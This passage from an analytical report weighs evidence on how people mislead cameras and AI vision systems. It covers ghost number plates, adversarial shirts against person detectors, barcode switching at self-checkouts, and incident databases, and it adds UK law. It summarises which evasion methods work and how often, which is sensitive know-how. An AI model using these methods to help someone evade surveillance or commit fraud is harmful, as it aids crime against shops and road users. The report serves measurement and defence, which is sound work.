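The RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* adds that later checks of around 800 vehicles put the figure at 38 per cent, three points lower, and suggests that enforcement had an effect. This is plausible, since Transport for London had issued more than 4,200 fines since buying more of the cameras in July 2023. But if both samples consisted of taxis picked at random, the margin of error on the drop would be about 4.5 points either way, so chance alone could easily explain it.

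Greater Manchester Police found the same motive at Manchester Airport, where taxi drivers used ghost plates to avoid the parking fee. This evasion clearly takes little skill, because drivers don't need to know how the cameras work. They pass the cameras several times a day and can easily tell whether a plate works by whether a bill arrives.

Criminals who want to move around unseen have a harder task than drivers avoiding one charge, because they have to defeat every camera on the route. If each camera independently has a 0.8 probability of failing to read a plate, the chance of passing ten cameras without a read is only about 11 per cent. Independence is again a simplification, since a plate that defeats one camera will tend to defeat similar ones. The report warns that terrorists could use ghost plates to get past surveillance around airports and government buildings, but the counts of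 taxis do not measure that risk.

### Cameras and hand-held devices that find the plates

A ghost plate can be detected because its appearance changes under different light in a way that an ordinary plate's does not. *New Traffic Cameras Can Detect 'Ghost Plates' Designed To Escape The Law* (Richman, 2026) describes a newer camera that takes both an infrared and a colour picture and uses AI to analyse them. Presumably the system flags a plate that is clear in colour but not in infrared. British police forces testing the camera have detected between a few hundred and a few thousand ghost plates a day at busy places.

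The length of the tests, nearly two years in some cases, is weak evidence that the system is accurate, though Richman takes it as a sign that the system works. A camera that gave many false alarms would also produce large daily totals. Taking separate pictures in two kinds of light is a sound idea, though, because a driver would have to defeat both to stay hidden, and an officer can notice a plate that is illegible in colour.

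Police can also identify ghost plates at the roadside with hand-held infrared viewers. According to the College of Policing's *Identifying ghost license plates* (2025), Manchester City Council bought 60 viewers at £135 each after Greater Manchester Police saw officers in West Yorkshire use one. By September 2025, Greater Manchester Police had identified 230 vehicles registered across 32 police force areas, including 130 in its own. The viewer also shows which characters a camera would miss, so officers can search camera records for the characters it would read.

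The devices do not work properly in daylight, which limits them to evenings and nights. The force cannot say how many fines have resulted, because the penalty notices do not identify ghost plates separately. The College classes the practice as "untested".

Some of the 230 vehicles had been involved in burglaries or armed robberies. According to the College, ghost plates are almost always connected with a more serious offence, but its examples include dodging fines, which is what most of these plates are for. Police also used the viewers on the vehicles of known sex offenders and were training a unit that pursues burglars' cars, and officers who check mainly suspects will find a strong link with crime.

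The Birmingham camera flagged 2,961 vehicles in two weeks, more than 12 times as many as Greater Manchester identified by hand in roughly a year. But someone still has to follow up a camera alert, whereas an officer with a viewer can stop the driver and fine them on the spot. Better detection may also persuade determined offenders to switch to cloned plates, which look normal in any light.

### What the government has promised

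The government responded within a month. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy*, published on 7 January 2026, promised a review of the plate standard, stricter checks on suppliers and a consultation on tougher penalties. It also promised research into the "full scale of the problem" and into using AI to identify illegal plates. The need for research into the scale implies that nobody in government knew it, despite the one-in-15 figure.

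In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates*, the department welcomed the parliamentary report and said it was considering the recommendations. In another answer on the site, it said it had not assessed the effect of illegal plates on ANPR because the Home Office runs that service. Good figures may be lacking partly because the department regulates plates but does not run the police cameras that fail to read them.

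The department said in its September 2026 press release on the new roads policing centre that police would also try out goggles that can detect such plates. A senior officer at the centre called the forces' earlier operation against ghost plates effective but gave no numbers. It would be most useful now for the centre to publish, for a random selection of roads, how many vehicles passed, how many the new cameras flagged, and how many of those the old cameras had missed.

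### Clothes that are meant to hide the wearer

Some designers sell clothes with printed patterns that are supposed to hide people from surveillance cameras, which can mean that the software misses the wearer's face or misses the person altogether. The disguises that worked for Petrelli and colleagues targeted face recognition, whereas most research on patterned clothing is about person detection. Person-detection software draws a box around everyone it finds in a picture, for example to count people or alert a guard. If it misses the wearer, it draws no box around them, but anyone who watches the recording can still see them.

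In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, showed in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* that a printed pattern could often make a detector miss the person holding it. They designed the pattern to fool YOLOv2, a detector that anyone can download. This is harder to do with a shirt than with a rigid sheet, because fabric creases and stretches as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) allowed for this in *Adversarial T-shirt!* and reported that their shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 with a success rate of 57 per cent in real video and 74 per cent in digital tests, compared with 18 per cent for an earlier method.

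As with road signs, the 57 per cent rate covers single video frames. The chance of walking past a camera undetected is lower, because a system may need to detect a person only once to raise an alarm. Over ten independent frames, the chance that it misses the wearer every time is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real chance would be higher, but still well below 57 per cent for anyone in view for more than a moment.

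The wearer's pose can also weaken the effect. A pattern on the chest doesn't work when the camera sees the wearer's back, and one turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide. Folded arms or a bag can cover part of it. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu et al., 2022) reported garments that worked from several angles, so specialists can reduce the problem of viewing angle.

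Distance weakens a computed pattern because the pattern covers fewer pixels in the image. A person who is 200 pixels tall at five metres is 50 pixels tall at 20 metres. A square pattern a quarter of the person's height shrinks from 2,500 pixels to about 160, and much of its fine detail disappears. The wearer also becomes harder to detect at long range, but a walking person's outline survives the loss of detail better than the pattern does.

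The greatest obstacle is probably that a pattern computed against one detector, such as YOLOv2 from 2016, often fails on another. Someone who buys a patterned shirt usually cannot find out which detector a shop or police force uses, and the operator can replace that detector with a software update. Published patterns mostly failed in the tests on cars on sale, which gives some idea of how much effectiveness a shirt might lose, although person detectors are different products.

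Buyers should therefore want to know which commercial cameras a garment has defeated, at what range, and how often the wearer stayed hidden for a whole walk past the camera. A comparison with an ordinary shirt in a busy print would also be useful, because any loud print might occasionally confuse a detector. A seller's video showing no detection box around the wearer provides none of this information.

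### Why the evidence for plates is stronger

A ghost plate keeps information from reaching the camera's sensor, so it can defeat many systems at once, and a software update alone may not help. The sensor captures a pattern on a shirt intact, so the pattern has to mislead the particular model that then analyses the image.

Police have found large numbers of camera-evading plates on ordinary roads, and London's authorities have lost thousands of cases a month, but nobody has counted carefully enough to say how common deliberate evasion is. Studies of clothing give more exact rates, but for detectors that the researchers chose.

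Most importantly, a driver who keeps getting fines will learn that a plate doesn't work and give up on it. Someone in a patterned jumper isn't told when a camera has detected them, so a useless garment can go on selling for years. The jumper may also make its wearer stand out to a human guard, whereas a ghost plate looks normal to passers-by.

Clothing can confuse cameras by accident. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The Camera That Mistook a Woman's Jumper for a Car* (2021) recalls a news story about a traffic enforcement camera that made this mistake, apparently because the software read the lettering on the jumper as a number plate. Such an error puts an unconnected driver at risk of a fine.

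## Switched barcodes and labels at self-checkouts

A switched barcode at a shop till works much like a cloned number plate. The scanner reads the code correctly, and the till charges for the product that code belongs to. The trick doesn't fool an AI model, and many tills don't use one to check the goods.

### What the till can sense

A barcode holds little more than a product number, which the till looks up in the shop's database to find a name and a price. One digit lets the scanner catch misreadings, but nothing ties the code to the object that carries it. A cashier handling the goods can notice that the name on the screen is wrong, but at a self-checkout the shopper does the scanning. *Self Checkout*, from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that commissions research on shop losses, lists barcode switching among the resulting losses.

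Many tills also compare the weight in the packing area with the expected weight of everything the shopper has scanned. This is mainly meant to catch unscanned items, though it will also catch some switches. In ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022), a survey of 93 retailers, 71 per cent of grocers and 30 per cent of other shops used weight checks. More retailers named weight checks as the most effective measure than named any other.

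Checkout staff were less impressed with weight checks than retailers were. *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (ECR Retail Loss, 2022) surveyed more than 6,000 of them, and 56 per cent said weight alerts went off many times an hour. Staff rated weight checks among the two least effective of six technologies, although most still thought they helped. Both retailers and staff gave opinions, not measurements, but staff have to deal with every false alarm.

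Cameras above the till can be used for missed-scan detection and item recognition. Missed-scan detection follows products across the scanner and raises an alert if one passes without a matching entry in the till's record. A switched barcode does produce an entry, so it would not trigger this alert. Item recognition compares the product's appearance with the product the barcode names, so it should detect the switch.

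### The Leicester study

The largest study of self-checkout losses came out in June 2026. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, led it for ECR Retail Loss, using data from 39 retailers with a combined annual turnover of €1 trillion. According to the university, losses rose by an average of 22 per cent in the first year after shops introduced self-checkouts. The university also reports that 54 per cent of transactions in the shops studied went through self-checkouts. These made up only 41 per cent of sales, according to RetailDetail, so the average self-checkout purchase was worth about 60 per cent of the average purchase at a staffed till.

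The 22 per cent covers all losses, including honest mistakes, although The Grocer describes it as theft. The Grocer also reports that losses were 33 per cent higher in shops with self-checkouts than in those without. This is weaker evidence of the machines' effect, because retailers don't choose at random which shops get them. Total losses were no higher than in 2018, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store, while The Grocer says losses linked to self-checkouts had grown as a share of sales. Both can be true if shops cut their other losses.

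Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) names barcode switching as one of the study's causes of loss. The university's summary gives a frequency and a cost for missed scans and for choosing the wrong product from the till's menu, but neither source gives these figures for barcode switching. The last column below multiplies the published frequency by the published cost.

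| Cause of loss | Share of self-checkout transactions | Average cost per incident | Cost per 10,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 | €250 to €1,200 |
| Wrong product chosen from the menu | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 | €27 to €30 |
| Leaving without paying | Much rarer | €88 | No figure |
| Switched barcode | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Switched barcodes are hard to count because the store's records show an ordinary sale. The closest thing to a measurement is the staff survey, in which supervisors reported seeing deliberate use of the wrong barcode less often than unscanned goods, unpaid transactions or misuse of the product menu, though one in ten thought it happened many times an hour. Avigilon calls barcode switching one of the most common forms of self-checkout theft, but it sells security cameras, so the staff answers are better evidence. Still,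 supervisors can report only what they notice. Most usually worked alone, and the largest group had seven or more machines to watch.

Audits of shops where customers scan goods with a handheld device as they walk round suggest that light checks can miss many errors. According to ECR Retail Loss, when staff rescanned a few items from selected customers, they found at least one error in 2.87 per cent of the checks. When staff rescanned everything for 20,000 customers picked at random, they found at least one error in 43.4 per cent, about 15 times the rate. These errors were of all kinds, and perhaps most were innocent.

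Stock records could give a rough count without any new equipment. If a shop received 30 units of a cheap product and its tills recorded 40 sales, at least ten of those sales were of something else. The shop would still have to separate switched barcodes from innocent mistakes, such as scanning one tin of cat food six times when buying six different flavours.

### How much of the loss is deliberate

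Retailers in the Leicester study attributed between 6 and 80 per cent of losses to theft. According to Convenience Store, these estimates concern unscanned goods. A till can't distinguish an item a shopper forgot to scan from one they chose not to scan, and each retailer seems to have decided for itself what to count as theft.

Earlier surveys gave averages nearer the middle. The 93 retailers attributed 43 per cent of losses at fixed self-checkouts to malicious behaviour, and those that had researched the question attributed 41 per cent. The checkout staff put the share at 51 per cent, but their estimates varied, with about a quarter between 21 and 40 per cent and another quarter between 61 and 80. Everseen, which sells camera software for checkouts, helped to fund both surveys.

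Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that "ordinary people making everyday mistakes" cause most of the loss. He may be right, but a range of 6 to 80 per cent is too wide to establish it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is self checkout a failed experiment* cites a survey by the loan company LendingTree in which 15 per cent of self-checkout users admitted stealing and 21 per cent said they had taken something by accident. Surveys like this don't settle the question either, because they count people, and one persistent thief may cost a shop more than dozens of forgetful customers.

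A missed scan can be an accident, but nobody is likely to replace one product's barcode with another's by accident. A proven switch is therefore good evidence of intent, which may be why it leads to criminal charges even when the sums are small.

### Four cases and how they came to light

The largest of the four cases is also the oldest. In *UPC Switching Scam*, security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) quotes from the guilty plea of an American who made false product labels on his home computer. The man admitted that over one year he and others had conspired to steal more than $1 million in goods from large retailers in five states and sell them on eBay. Schneier remarked that this would take "a lot of really clueless checkout clerks". If the goods did go past cashiers, the cashiers were a weaker safeguard than one might expect. The post does not explain how investigators caught the group.

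More recent cases involve less money. In February 2025 police in Idaho arrested a man accused of using a homemade barcode to buy a $300 grill for about 70 cents, the price of a tin of soup. Kiosk Marketplace's *Idaho man charged with felony burglary after alleged Walmart self-checkout scam* (2025) reports that officers traced him to his home, where he allegedly confessed. It is unclear what first alerted the shop.

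In April 2026, staff at a Walmart in Arkansas stopped a man and a woman over $188.76 of groceries. According to MySaline (2026), a local news site, store security had watched them pick out the goods and go to a self-checkout, where police say the woman scanned a cheaper item's barcode instead of the correct ones. Both reportedly admitted it. Earlier theft convictions raised the charges of computer fraud and theft to felonies. Neither this report nor the one from Idaho includes a verdict.

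A recent scheme without false barcodes involved a much larger sum. In September 2026, 95.5 WSB's *2 sentenced in $362K Walmart theft scheme across Georgia, other states* (2026) reported prison terms of 10 and 20 years for two men whom investigators had linked to 51 thefts in 11 states, totaling $362,844, or about $7,100 per theft. The men hid expensive goods in the packaging of cheaper ones and paid the cheaper price. Each box carried its own genuine barcode, so software comparing the two would have found nothing wrong.

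Investigators built that case from a single theft of nearly $15,000 in December 2022. More than three years later, a security officer spotted one of the men in Atlanta, which led to his arrest. None of the four reports credits camera software with the discovery. Court cases are a poor sample because they leave out people who were never noticed.

They do suggest that a switch can cost far more than a missed scan. The Idaho grill would have cost the shop about as much as a hundred missed scans at the study's average. If the average switch lost a shop €20, a figure invented for illustration, total losses from switches would match those from missed scans once one transaction in 170 to 800 involved a switch, depending on which end of the study's range applies. Switches could therefore be expensive even if they are rare, so the lack of data on their frequency matters more than it seems.

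### Whether recognition cameras close the gap

Recognising goods at a till is hard because a shop may stock as many as 50,000 products and shoppers won't wait long for an answer. *RPC* (2019), which introduced a set of checkout pictures for researchers, explains that developers cannot photograph every combination of goods at the counter, or even every product, because the stock keeps changing. They have to train models largely on pictures of single items taken in controlled conditions, which look rather different from a pile of shopping.

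Checking for a switched barcode is easier than identifying a product from scratch, because the software only has to decide whether the item matches the product on the label. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of confusing an item with any other given product, a search through 50,000 products would produce at least one false match for 39 per cent of items (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰). A comparison with only the product on the label would wrongly approve a switch once in 100,000 times. Real errors aren't spread this evenly. ECR Retail Loss describes retailers trying this narrower check on loose goods, where the system only has to notice, for example, that an item being sold as onions is not onions.

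False alarms are the larger difficulty. Suppose one scanned item in 5,000 has a switched barcode, and a camera catches 90 per cent of switches but wrongly flags one ordinary item in 200. Out of a million items, it would catch 180 switches and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only one alert in 29 would be genuine. For about half the alerts to be genuine, the camera could wrongly flag only one ordinary item in 5,000. A supervisor who already struggles with weight alerts would soon learn to dismiss the camera's alerts as well.

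Shops can soften this by asking the shopper to check first. In the Leicester study, on-screen prompts to check or rescan an item led customers to correct themselves in more than 80 per cent of cases. A prompt takes an honest customer a few seconds and lets a dishonest one back out without an argument. A correction saves the shop the loss, but doesn't show how many of these errors were attempted thefts.

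The published measurements mostly concern missed scans. Technology that identifies them reduced losses by 9 per cent, according to the University of Leicester, while monitors showing shoppers their own picture cut losses by 12 per cent. These averages may not hold in every shop. Tesco's trial of such monitors was inconclusive in large shops but showed a marked reduction in losses in small ones, according to ECR Retail Loss' *Using Video Analytics to Manage Self-Checkout Losses*.

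Vendors' figures are much higher. Scandit, which sells scanning software, claims that its new camera system recovers or deters more than 75 per cent of losses attributed to self-checkouts, according to Retail Times' *Scandit enters loss prevention market with Self-Checkout (SCO) solution* (2026). The gap may be partly because the percentages are shares of different totals. If the 9 per cent refers to a shop's total losses, and self-checkouts cause 23 per cent of those, as retailers estimated in 2022, the technology would remove about 39 per cent of self-checkout losses, which is still only around half of Scandit's figure. The announcement lists losses from missed scans, skipped items, goods left in the trolley and abandoned transactions, but not from switched barcodes.

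There seems to be no independent figure for how many switched barcodes a camera catches in a working shop. In 2022, alerts for barcode switching were among the measures retailers had deployed least, though 41 per cent of grocers were testing or planning some form of product recognition. Promotional accounts such as Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations* describe models trained on large amounts of checkout video to recognise items, but don't show how often the models are right.

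Better detection of missed scans may make switching more common. Some retailers in the Leicester study predicted that shoppers would adapt this way, according to Convenience Store, but nobody has yet published evidence of such a shift.

### Whether they open a new one

Item recognition adds a model to the till that somebody could try to mislead with an optimised pattern or, if the model is multimodal, with written words. Whether this makes the shop less safe depends on what the camera replaces. If the camera were an extra check on the barcode and a trick defeated it 30 per cent of the time, it would still stop 70 per cent of the switches that now go through. The offender would have to mislead the scanner with the label and the camera with the appearance of the goods.

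Shops without tills are more exposed because their sensors have to identify goods without a barcode. Amazon's Go system, unveiled in 2016, used cameras, sensors and weight pads to work out what each customer had taken. In the 2022 survey, 12 per cent of grocers had deployed a similar system to at least a small degree. If such a system mistook one product for another, the weight pads might catch the error, but there would be no barcode scan to check against.

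There seems to be no published case of anyone using a printed pattern or a misleading written label to make a shop's cameras mistake one product for another. There also seems to be no independent test of a commercial system against such attempts. Knowledge at Wharton reports that thieves have learned to get round cameras, scales and overworked attendants, but its examples involve hiding goods from the equipment or giving the till false information. Few thieves have a reason to study the camera's software as long as a false barcode works at an ordinary till.

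Only about a third of the retailers in an annual survey planned to invest in self-checkouts in 2026, far fewer than the year before, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). When checkout staff were asked in 2022 to pick the single most effective remedy for losses, 37 per cent chose more staff, well ahead of any other option. They had an obvious interest in that answer, though the Arkansas arrests, at least, began with employees watching the shop.

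## How often misuse is recorded, and what attackers choose

Switched barcodes, like most ways of misleading a camera, are hard to count, so people who want figures turn to public databases of AI failures. These contain only the cases that somebody noticed and published, which may be a small part of the total.

### Three public records

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, builds its AI incident monitor from news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups the articles into events, and language models then sort the events that involve AI. An event is an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of rights, and a hazard if it could plausibly have led to such harm. The OECD does not verify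 the articles and accepts that they probably cover only some of the world's cases.

The AI Incident Database belongs to the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the five-question test its editors apply. To record an incident, they need a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a near miss, and at least one adequate source. If the source describes only a weakness or a risk, they file it as an "issue" instead.

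MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies, from the American non-profit MITRE. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the AI counterpart of MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Its cases need not involve harm, and several were tests by researchers.

The totals depend heavily on these rules. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, after years of collecting. The OECD's page gives two different daily averages for its monitor, around 10 and 30 incidents and hazards. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add 1,366 entries in about four and a half months. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

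### How many entries involve a misled camera

Tuovinen and Halunen did the most careful search, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* In November 2023 they searched six databases, including the AI Incident Database but not the OECD's monitor or ATLAS. They looked for reliably reported events in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI itself and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents met all the criteria, 27 met them in part, and eight had too little detail to judge.

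Only one of the six, the $77 million tax fraud in China, involved a camera. Tuovinen and Halunen describe it as a camera hijack, which would make it a digital attack, so none of the six was clearly a physical manipulation. The other cases included photos and masks used at face checks, and attacks on self-driving cars, but most of the partial matches were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent.

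The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database contain at least five entries about people deliberately misleading a camera. Three are in the monitor:

- OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks*, on the Wenzhou case
- OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos*, on the Which? phone tests
- OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), on the painted wall

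The AI Incident Database has an entry on a 2017 mask demonstration against Apple's Face ID and a press report of McAfee's road sign test. Only the Wenzhou entry is about people who fooled a system for their own benefit.

Five is a minimum, because neither organisation seems to publish a total for physical manipulation. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors seldom fill them in.

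The database's rules also exclude much of the most common misuse. A switched barcode at an ordinary till would not qualify, because no AI system helps cause the harm. An aggregate count of ghost plates, like the West Midlands pilot, would be classed as an issue at most, because it describes a pattern rather than individual events. A taxi that blocks traffic because of a cone would normally qualify as an incident. Ranking types of misuse by number of entries could therefore place cones above number plates, although plate evasion is almost certainly far more frequent.

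### Why the counts mislead

Successful evasion usually goes unnoticed. As an invented example, if one in ten cases were noticed, one in ten of those reached the press and one in two of those entered a database, each entry would represent 200 cases. These shares also differ between types of misuse, since people are much more likely to notice a stranded taxi than a number plate that a camera failed to read.

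Failed attempts are missing too. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, an event is not normally a near miss if a built-in safeguard worked as designed, so a face check that rejects a printed photo leaves no entry. Without the failures, the entries cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

The press prefers unusual stories. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records an event in which nobody was harmed and nobody had tried to mislead the car. Burger King later used the incident in its advertising. Tuovinen and Halunen think self-driving cars appear so often in their results because journalists and researchers pay them so much attention, not because they are especially vulnerable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks each theme's share of media coverage, so a rising line may mean more incidents or just more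 media interest.

The incident records also list demonstrations alongside crimes. The monitor's software classed the Which? tests as "realized harm", although the testers had unlocked phones only to find out whether they could. It gave the Tesla wall test the severity "AI incident", while its note on one of the articles recorded no actual harm. Atherton and McGregor's guide now normally excludes demonstrations from the incident list, but older ones remain.

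One event can also appear several times. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports in March 2026, about four per incident, so counting reports overstates the number of events about fourfold. Its editors attach later reports to the original incident. The OECD's software collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A story that runs for months, like the Denver eggings, could therefore produce several OECD entries.

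The intent behind AI incidents is often unknown. In a classification of 100 early incidents in the AI Incident Database, 72 were rated as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear, so the deliberate or expected share could be between 4 and 28 per cent. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues collected 32 security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target* and found that published accounts usually left out the details needed to study the attackers' motives.

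### Looking for attackers who calculate

Gilmer and colleagues had argued, based on attackers' goals, that attackers would choose crude methods. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They first searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning software detects phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that had been known for decades.

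This is good evidence that crude methods still work against modern software, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contained only pages the detector had scored as uncertain. If an attacker had computed a page that the detector accepted with high confidence, it would not have been among the 9,000.

The team's third source was a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the work involved.

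Researchers seldom measure how much work an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of those gave the attack's cost in money, and none counted the attacker's time.

Phishing is a useful comparison, though it doesn't involve cameras. A phisher can try again from home and use the same trick on thousands of victims, which should make a careful design more worthwhile. If phishers still prefer old tricks, a person who has to stand in front of a camera has even less reason to compute an optimised pattern. The team's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients, the calculation behind such patterns, was "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is much more cautious than the title of their paper.

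### Eight cases and six objections

Raff and colleagues started from published cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, and added some well-known studies that claimed to be practical. They left out ATLAS cases without a detailed outside source and those that relied on human effort alone. They checked each of the remaining eight for six problems that would make it doubtful as a real attack, and a case could have several.

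| Problem | Cases (of 8) |
|---|---|
| An easier method would achieve the same goal | 1 |
| The attack would not give a real attacker what they want | 4 |
| Ordinary measures outside machine learning would largely stop it | 2 |
| Researchers tested it only in an academic setting | 3 |
| Researchers attacked a realistic or real system without malice | 1 |
| Outsiders reported the weakness to the victim, who acted on it | 3 |

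Two of the eight cases involved someone trying to mislead a camera. One was a printed sticker on a hat, meant to stop face recognition. It worked much less well on other models, and it was the only case in which the team thought an attacker would have an easier way. The other was the Chinese tax fraud, the only one of the eight in which criminals are known to have stolen money.

The most common doubt in the table is about motive, and Raff and colleagues rely on their own judgement of what an attacker would want. Their judgement is reasonable for a hat that draws attention to its wearer, but they can miss unusual motives, such as those of a man who spends weeks throwing eggs at taxis.

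More importantly, the review left out cases that relied only on human effort, which removed the low-skill attacks. It supports the claim that skilled attacks on models are rare outside research, but it does not measure how often people use a photo, a mask or a cone.

Grosse and colleagues point out that practitioners in an earlier study had reported evasion attacks on systems in use, so the absence of such cases from a public database does not mean there were none. Three years later, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) support the sceptics' main finding. They write in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, and that nobody has yet used attacks optimised against a model on a large scale. But they cite Apruzzese and colleagues and earlier work by Grosse's team for this, so their paper adds little new evidence. They still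 recommend preparing for such attacks because the harm could be great.

### Whether AI tools change the choice

All of this evidence rests on the assumption that attack skills are hard to acquire, and AI assistants may make them easier to acquire. Krawczyk and colleagues write that even non-technical people may now be able to carry out complex attacks. Their examples are malware, phishing, deepfakes and attacks that overload websites, none of which requires putting an object in front of a camera. There seems to be no published measurement of how much an AI assistant helps an untrained person attack a camera this way.

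The closest evidence concerns written words. In the Santa Cruz experiments, a language model proposed the texts for the signs, and in the QuISE tests, AI-written text often misled a model that handwritten labels had barely affected. AI can therefore do some of the work that used to need an expert, although specialists set up both experiments.

Many methods, such as holding up a photo or putting down a cone, are already easy, so an assistant adds almost nothing. It could help more with optimised patterns, but it could not make an unskilled person more capable than an expert. In the test of four cars, even specialists seldom managed to hide a sign. The results for false signs are less reassuring, because the specialists' sheets worked on both cars they tried.

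Faster design would matter most to people who repeat an offence. Suppose a crude method takes two hours of work per success, while a computed one takes 200 hours to design and then one hour per success. The computed method saves an hour each time, so it takes 200 successes to make up for the design work. If an AI assistant cut that work to 20 hours, it would take only 20. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a change would probably appear first among people who deceive the same kind of camera every day, rather than among one-off saboteurs.

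People using an AI assistant still have to be there in person, and the assistant cannot tell them whether an attempt worked if the system gives no sign. A controlled trial could measure how much AI still helps by giving untrained volunteers the same task on a closed site, half of them with an AI assistant. If 5 per cent succeeded without help and 15 per cent with it, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

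### What would give a true rate

Calculating the true rate of misuse requires the number of attempts and the number of opportunities to make one. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies check a random sample of their models' decisions by hand. If n random checks find no misuse, the true rate is probably below about 3 / n, at 95 per cent confidence.

Random checks work well for common misuse. If one vehicle in 15 had a plate that cameras could not read, checking 2,000 random vehicles would measure that share to within about one percentage point. But if only one road sign in 100,000 were altered, it would take about 300,000 checks, none finding an altered sign, to show that the rate was no higher than that. For rare but dangerous attacks, it makes more sense to examine the signs and the car's records after every relevant crash.

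The sample must come from everything that passed the camera, because an auditor who checks only successful plate reads will never find a plate that the camera missed. Choosing random minutes of raw video avoids this problem, as does a separate count from a sensor in the road. The West Midlands pilot was a rare systematic attempt to count, but no rate can be calculated from it without published traffic totals.

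Two independent checks can also show how many cases both miss. Suppose shop staff find 40 switched barcodes in a month, a review of the video finds 30, and six appear on both lists. The staff found a fifth of the reviewers' cases, which suggests that they found about a fifth of all cases and that the total is about 200. This estimate will be too low if both checks tend to catch the same clumsy offenders.

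Besides counting cases, auditors would need to record details of each one. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes that incident reports include the attacker's intent, what they had access to and which defences were in place. For cameras, it would help to add whether the object was home-made or a copy of a published design, and whether an AI tool helped to make it. Intent will often remain uncertain, since a dirty number plate and a doctored one may look the same in the camera's records. Auditors should therefore count doubtful cases separately.

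## Who answers for the harm

A criminal court usually has to decide what a person intended, which incident records often leave out. A company, however, may have to pay compensation for an injury that somebody else caused deliberately. There seems to be no published judgment dividing responsibility between a person who altered a scene to mislead a camera and the company whose product misread it, so lawyers have to work from statutes and from cases about other machines.

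### Offences that need no new law

Switching a barcode to pay less is theft or fraud in most places. Fraud used to be difficult to apply to machines, because deception seemed to require a person who believed the lie. The Fraud Act 2006 settled this in England and Wales by providing that a person can make a false representation to a machine, "with or without human intervention". Holding a photograph of someone else up to a payment terminal can therefore be fraud even if nobody is watching, provided the person acts dishonestly and means to gain something or cause a loss.

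The clearest rule covers number plates. British regulations from 2001 forbid treating a plate in any way that impairs a true photograph of it, even if people can read it easily. The police do not have to prove which fine or toll the driver was avoiding. The maximum fine is £1,000. A taxi driver who dodged a £5 airport charge three times a day would save that much in about ten weeks, which helps explain why ministers promised to consult on tougher penalties. Using a registration mark fraudulently, as drivers with cloned plates do, can lead to two years in prison.

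Altering a road sign can be a serious crime whether or not a camera misreads it. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person in England or Wales who interferes with a sign faces up to seven years in prison if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Most people might not see the danger in a small mark that would not mislead a human driver. But under the Act, courts must consider what the accused knew, so someone who put the mark there because it misleads cars could not rely on other people's ignorance.

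Hiding from a camera is usually lawful in itself. The new British offence of concealing one's identity applies only in areas that police have designated around a protest, so a commuter wearing a patterned jumper elsewhere commits no offence.

### Damage in Denver and San Francisco

These offences fit obstruction less well, because stopping a car may not damage it. After the taxi eggings in Denver, a spokesman for the district attorney said there had been no damage and "we don't believe that a crime was committed". Stumpf reports that Waymo disagrees, because it had to take the cars out of service and pay to clean them. According to Tangermann, the district attorney's office has since said it will work with the City Attorney's Office, which enforces the city's own ordinances.

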